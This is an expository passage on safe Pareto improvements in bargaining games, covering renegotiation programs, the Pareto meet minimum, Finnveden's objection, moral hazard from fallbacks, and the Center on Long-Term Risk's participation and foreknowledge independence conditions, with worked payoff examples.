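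Vojta Kovařík gives the example of two friends who go out together. Each wants to be the "cool guy" and have the other as his wingman, and if neither gives way, they both get nothing. An SPI could replace that outcome with a lottery for the better role. But the friends would then have to bargain over the odds, and a wide range of odds can be an equilibrium if each friend insists on his share.

Kovařík thinks these two friends could choose equal odds. Oesterheld and Conitzer likewise expect players in a symmetric game to choose a symmetric SPI. In the Scheduling Game, the players could toss a fair coin between slots 1 and 2 after a mismatch, which is worth 2 to each of them. But many disputes aren't symmetric, and then each player may propose a different division as the natural one.

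Players may still disagree about fairness when they choose between SPIs. This limits the advantage that DiGiovanni sees in SPIs, which is that players needn't agree on what a fair deal is.

### What the players gain from any good repair

Oesterheld accepts that in some games choosing an SPI is no easier than the original problem. But he replies that in other games, every SPI that can't be improved further gives a player a large gain in one of the outcomes. That player has a strong reason to accept even an SPI that favours the other side.

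The Demand Game shows what he means, if we suppose the countries will consider only peaceful replacements for war. War gives each country −3, and the peaceful outcomes give them (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2). Each country therefore gains at least 3 from any peaceful replacement, and they disagree only about how much more each gets, up to 2. In the Scheduling Game, each player is sure to gain only 1 from repairing a mismatch, and the players also disagree about up to 2 more.

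This makes holding out less attractive for Bobbesia than for Player 2. Suppose Bobbesia thinks Aliceland will name (0, 2) with probability p and (2, 0) otherwise. Compared with war, Bobbesia gains 5p on average by naming (0, 2) and 3(1 − p) by naming (2, 0). It should hold out only if p is above 3/8, whereas Player 2's threshold is 1/4. The selection problem remains, but Bobbesia has to be more optimistic than Player 2 to risk the whole improvement for a better share.

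A player can also avoid the problem by accepting the other player's demand. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest an instruction to accept whatever SPI the other player demands, as long as it can't be safely improved further. If Player 1 does this and Player 2 demands slot 2 after every mismatch, she expects 1.8 and he expects 2.2, on the usual belief about the default. This is less than she would like but more than the 1.6 she expects without an SPI.

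But she may not want to be so compliant. If Player 2 would have accepted slot 1, she has unnecessarily given up 2 in every mismatch. And if he is just as compliant, one of them still has to make the first demand.

### The least a player gets in an efficient outcome

A compliant Player 1 gets 1 instead of 0 after a mismatch. DiGiovanni and colleagues try to show that players can secure this much without giving up their favourite slot.

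An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between the two. Among these, Player 1 likes slot 2 least and Player 2 likes slot 1 least, and each gets a payoff of 1 from their least-liked slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of lowest payoffs the *Pareto meet minimum*, a term they take from the economist Matthew Rabin. If E is the set of efficient outcomes, player i's part of it is

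min uᵢ(a) over all a in E.

In the Scheduling Game it is (1, 1). Slot 3 gives the players these payoffs but isn't efficient, since slot 1 is better for Player 1 and no worse for Player 2.

Rabin showed that players who talk before a game get at least these payoffs if they know each other's strategies, but may get less if they can be wrong about each other. DiGiovanni and colleagues want the same guarantee for players whose beliefs may be wrong, and they use programs that can renegotiate to get it.

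In the dispute over territory worth 100, where each country expects to lose 50 from a war, the Pareto meet minimum is 0 for each country, because the worst efficient agreement for a country gives all the territory to the other side without a fight. If both countries could be sure of at least 0, they would avoid the war, even if they couldn't agree on who should get the territory.

The guarantee is much less useful in the original Demand Game, where an armed country can invade an unarmed one, giving the invader 5 and the other country −5. No outcome gives the invader more than 5, so the invasion is efficient, and the Pareto meet minimum is (−5, −5). War gives each country −3, so a guarantee of at least −5 doesn't rule it out. The guarantee rules out a conflict only if the conflict is worse for at least one player than that player's worst efficient outcome.

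### Naming more than one replacement

DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable replacements, so the players don't have to name exactly the same one. If the two sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. If they don't overlap, the players get the default outcome.

Suppose Player 1 is thinking of naming only slot 1 after a mismatch. The table shows what happens if she adds slot 3 or both other slots to her set.

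| Player 2 accepts | She names slot 1 | She names slots 1 and 3 | She names all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Slots 2 and 3 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Slots 1 and 3 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 |
| All three | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 3, 1 or 1, 3 |

Adding slot 3 never leaves Player 1 worse off if Player 2's set stays the same. If both players accept slots 1 and 3, the rule picks slot 1, because it is better for her and no worse for him. They meet in slot 3 only when they would otherwise not have met. If Player 2 reasons the same way and adds slot 3 to slot 2, each can hold out for their favourite and they will still meet.

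Adding slot 2 is riskier. It helps her if he accepts nothing else, but it may lower her payoff by 2 if he would also have accepted slot 1. He would then have a reason to remove slot 1 from his set, because doing so would guarantee him 3. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore have each player add only outcomes that raise the other player's payoff to his Pareto meet minimum and no further.

The outcomes she adds have to depend on what she would otherwise get. Suppose the programs would have agreed on a lottery with probability 0.6 of slot 1, 0.2 of slot 3, and 0.2 of no meeting. This is worth 2 to Player 1 and 0.8 to Player 2. If she added slot 3 to her set, the rule might pick it, and she would get 1 instead of 2. Her program therefore adds only outcomes that give her at least 2 and give him exactly 1, such as an even lottery between slots 1 and 3.

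Theorem 3 of DiGiovanni and colleagues generalizes this. It applies to any subjective equilibrium in which a player would get less than her Pareto meet minimum. If every player adds outcomes in the way just described, the new programs also form a subjective equilibrium with the same beliefs, and every player gets at least her Pareto meet minimum.

As with ordinary renegotiation, the theorem requires that players don't expect to be punished for using these programs. Each player must also be certain that the other won't respond to the outcomes she adds by narrowing his own set in a way that hurts her. DiGiovanni and colleagues thought this second requirement was reasonable because Player 1 adds no outcome that would be better for Player 2 and worse for her than the one they would otherwise reach. Player 2 therefore seemed to have no reason to exclude an outcome that Player 1 liked.

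When the players add only outcomes that are at least as good for both of them as the previous choice, the rule that picks from the overlap must also choose an outcome at least as good for both as the previous one. DiGiovanni and colleagues don't expect the players to disagree over which rule to use, because the players could get the same results under another rule by narrowing their sets.

Theorem 3 doesn't guarantee an efficient outcome. Suppose each player thinks they will probably get their own favourite slot after a mismatch because the other will accept it. Both then have a reason to add slot 3 but nothing more generous, so they meet in slot 3 and get 1 each, even though a fair coin toss would have been worth 2 to each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that in any game where the players' interests conflict, some beliefs lead the players to do no better than the Pareto meet minimum, even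 if they can renegotiate repeatedly.

### The flaw in the argument

The researcher Lukas Finnveden raised the earlier objection that the fallback can encourage Player 2 to demand more. If Player 1 names only slot 1, Player 2 has to accept it to get anything. Once she adds slot 3, he can refuse slot 1 and still get a payoff of 1. He loses nothing by refusing, and he may gain if she would also accept slot 2.

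Player 1 has added nothing that Player 2 would like better, but that isn't enough, because she has also reduced what he loses by rejecting what she likes.

Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that he would accept slot 1 after a mismatch, and a 20% chance that he would accept only slots 2 and 3. If she names only slot 1, she expects 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from the renegotiation. If she adds slot 3 and his set doesn't change, she expects 2.6. Now let x be the share of the players willing to accept slot 1 who drop it when they see the fallback. Each of them costs her 2, so she expects

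2.6 − 0.8 × 2x = 2.6 − 1.6x.

This is below 2.4 if x is above 1/8. Player 1 might therefore do better by not offering the fallback, in which case the guarantee that depends on it would fail.

The authors have accepted the criticism, and the Center on Long-Term Risk hopes to repair the argument by making the offer conditional. Player 1's program would add slot 3 only if Player 2's program didn't become more demanding as a result. If he dropped slot 1 in response, she would withdraw slot 3, and he would get 0 instead of 1.

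This repair remains unconfirmed, and the Center on Long-Term Risk has meanwhile weakened its claims. It originally summarized the theorem as needing only "mild assumptions on players' beliefs", but in July 2026 it changed the description of those assumptions to "arguably strong". So it is still unclear how far selfish players can rely on reaching the Pareto meet minimum.

Even a successful repair would still only compare what Player 2's program would accept with and without Player 1's fallback. Player 2 may have written a more demanding program because he expected other players to offer fallbacks. That program could pass the comparison, because it would be just as demanding if Player 1 removed her fallback.

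### When the fallback changes the demands

An SPI improves on any given way of playing. It may still hurt the players if they play differently because they know about it.

In the Scheduling Game, let each player either insist on their own favourite slot or yield by going to the other player's favourite. If both insist or both yield, they miss each other. Suppose the players make slot 3 the fallback, so that a mismatch now pays (1, 1) instead of (0, 0):

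| Player 1 \ Player 2 | Insists on slot 2 | Yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Insists on slot 1** | 1, 1 (was 0, 0) | 3, 1 |
| **Yields** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 (was 0, 0) |

Neither player loses from this change if both play as before. But Player 1 now gets 1 if she yields, whatever Player 2 does. If she insists, she gets 3 when he yields and 1 when he doesn't. So insisting is never worse for her than yielding and is better when he yields, and the same is true for him with the roles reversed.

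The fallback removes the danger that made the players willing to give way. If both insist, each gets 1. By default each expected 1.6, because the assistants would usually have agreed on slot 1 or slot 2.

This is an example of moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they are insured. The payoff of 1 is also what the Pareto meet minimum guarantees. That guarantee limits how much the players can lose by being stubborn, but it doesn't protect the payoff they expected from the default.

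Whether they are worse off depends on how well they would have coordinated. If they mismatch with probability m and the two favourite slots are otherwise equally likely, each player expects 2(1 − m) by default. Getting 1 for certain is worse if m is below 1/2. Players who usually agree therefore have more to lose from a fallback that makes them insist.

The quality of the fallback matters too. If a mismatch led to a fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2, insisting would be strictly better than yielding for both players, so they would always insist and always toss the coin. Each would get 2 on average, which is more than the default gave them. But a player who expected to get 2.4 from the default would lose 0.4, even though the coin toss is an SPI for anyone who keeps playing as before.

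Sometimes only one side loses. Kovařík's example is a caravan carrying goods worth 10 through a forest where bandits may ambush it. Both sides spend 1 on food. If armed bandits attack and the caravan gives in, goods worth 2 are destroyed and the two sides share the rest, so each ends up with 3. If the caravan resists, the goods are lost in the fight and each gets −2.

They could adopt an SPI in which the bandits attack without weapons and the caravan reacts as if they were armed. The table shows the payoffs, with the merchant's first:

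| What the merchant tells the caravan | Armed attack | Unarmed attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Give in** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| **Resist** | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

In each row, the SPI makes both sides better off. But the merchant, who sends out the caravan, can choose the row. Without the SPI, he tells the caravan to give in, since 3 is better than −2. If he knows that the bandits will come unarmed, he tells it to resist, since 9 is better than 4. The bandits then get −1 instead of 3. Even if they left the caravan alone and foraged, they would get only 0.

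The bandits would therefore do better to refuse the SPI if the merchant could see their refusal before giving his instructions. They object because the SPI will change which row the merchant chooses, not because of the improvement it makes in either row.

### Treating the harmless clash as a real one

Oesterheld and Conitzer's instructions for the Demand Game prevent part of this problem. Because Alice and Bob must treat the harmless clash as a war, the people who make the demands can't take advantage of the fact that it is harmless.

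The players in the Scheduling Game could do the same. They would tell their assistants to count the fallback meeting in slot 3 as worth 0, although it is worth 1 to each player. This returns the assistants' payoffs in the table to what they were, so insisting is again a mistake if the other assistant insists. If the assistants play as they would have by default, each player expects 1.8.

This works for decisions that the assistants make after receiving their instructions. It doesn't stop Player 1 from changing something else, such as her choice of assistant. She still knows that a mismatch will really be worth 1 to her.

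Suppose she can choose a tougher assistant. With this one, the assistants would agree on slot 1 with probability 0.45, agree on slot 2 with probability 0.2, and miss each other with probability 0.35. These are the players' expected payoffs:

| Player 1's assistant | No fallback | Slot 3 as the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 1.6, 1.6 | 1.8, 1.8 |
| **Tougher** | 1.55, 1.05 | 1.9, 1.4 |

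Without a fallback, Player 1 prefers the ordinary assistant because the tougher one misses too many meetings. With the fallback, she prefers the tougher one. Player 2 then expects 1.4, less than the 1.6 he expected before an SPI was an option, even if both assistants treat slot 3 as worthless, as instructed.

Kovařík thinks this kind of adjustment may be very hard to prevent or detect. A player who learns that SPIs are common might start to favour more aggressive representatives, perhaps without realising why. Even if nobody intends it, aggressive representatives may do better once clashes are less harmful, and so become more common. He concludes that an SPI works as intended only if the players otherwise behave as if SPIs didn't exist.

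Oesterheld agrees that players have to keep the rest of their behaviour the same, but he thinks this is often realistic. He imagines two people who send lawyers to play a game for them. The clients sign contracts that pay each lawyer according to the payoffs in the modified game, and they promise to make no other payments. A client could beg her lawyer never to give in, but the lawyer would have a financial reason to ignore her.

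The client might still hire a more aggressive lawyer than usual. Oesterheld doubts that clients could easily tell how aggressive a lawyer is, but Kovařík suspects that people are better at this than they realise. The problem is smaller if the client uses her regular lawyer or if the meeting is a one-off, and larger if she has years to prepare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda quotes Oesterheld's example of someone who plans to let an AI manage his resources in 20 years and makes many decisions differently in the meantime because he expects to use surrogate goals.

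### Which default should the players preserve?

To handle this problem, the Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions on a player's demands. Seen from Player 2's side, they are:

- *Participation independence.* Player 1 makes the same demands as she would if he didn't take part in the SPI.
- *Foreknowledge independence.* Player 1 makes the same demands as she would if she had known, before setting them, that he wouldn't take part.

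A player can satisfy the first condition and violate the second. In the Center's example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other agent takes part in the SPI. But she would have demanded only 50% if she had known beforehand that he wouldn't take part, so her expectation about his decision has already raised her demand.

The same thing happens with the tougher assistant. Suppose Player 1 chooses it because she expects Player 2 to accept the fallback, and it then bargains the same way whether he accepts or not. She satisfies participation independence, and he gains by accepting, because he expects 1.4 if he accepts and 1.05 if he refuses. But she violates foreknowledge independence, because she would have chosen the ordinary assistant if she had known he would refuse. If she had satisfied this condition as well, he would have expected 1.8.

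Participation independence ensures that accepting doesn't leave Player 2 worse off than refusing now would. This is a little like meeting the participation constraint after the designer has already lowered the outside option. Player 2 takes part willingly, but he may still be worse off than if nobody had expected an SPI.

Foreknowledge independence protects the earlier baseline, the demands Player 1 would have made without counting on the other player's cooperation. It also limits the damage if she expects him to cooperate and he doesn't. If the other agent in the Center's example always demands 50% and never takes part in SPIs, a demand for 50% leads to a deal and a demand for 60% leads to conflict. The Center has AI developers in mind. If they prepare a system to use SPIs without changing its demands, they at least don't make conflict more likely with systems that refuse to use them.

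Researchers still disagree about whether Player 2 needs foreknowledge independence before he will accept. The Center finds the argument for participation independence simple, since accepting leaves a player in no worse a bargaining position than refusing. It is less sure of the argument for foreknowledge independence, though it reports that some researchers consider the condition important. It also calls its definitions of both conditions provisional.

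In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, participation independence holds automatically because the players choose their programs independently and a renegotiation program uses the same default program whether or not the other player renegotiates. This and their assumptions about punishment are enough for each player to prefer renegotiating. But Player 1 may still have chosen a bolder default because she expected Player 2 to renegotiate.

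A selfish Player 2 might insist on foreknowledge independence if he can influence her choice. Once she has chosen the tougher assistant, he loses 0.35 by refusing the fallback. But suppose he announces beforehand that he will refuse it if she chooses that assistant. If she believes him, she compares 1.55 with the 1.8 she can get from the ordinary assistant, and chooses the ordinary one. Let d be the probability that his announcement works. He expects 1.8 if it does and 1.05 if it doesn't, compared with 1.4 if he accepts whatever she does. The announcement benefits him if

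1.8d + 1.05(1 − d) > 1.4,

that is, if d is above 7/15, or about 47%. He has a reason to refuse some SPIs even though each one would improve on the strategies that the players had already chosen.

Surrogate goals could help Player 1 satisfy the other player's demand, provided she adopts them before making any demands. Her representative then sets the demands, and it has something to lose from a clash. The Center therefore thinks adopting surrogate goals first matters more if foreknowledge independence turns out to be necessary.

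Player 2 would also need a way to check what Player 1 had done. He could check participation independence by reading her program, which shows how she would treat him if he refused to take part. To check foreknowledge independence, he would need other evidence, such as proof that she adopted the surrogate goal first.
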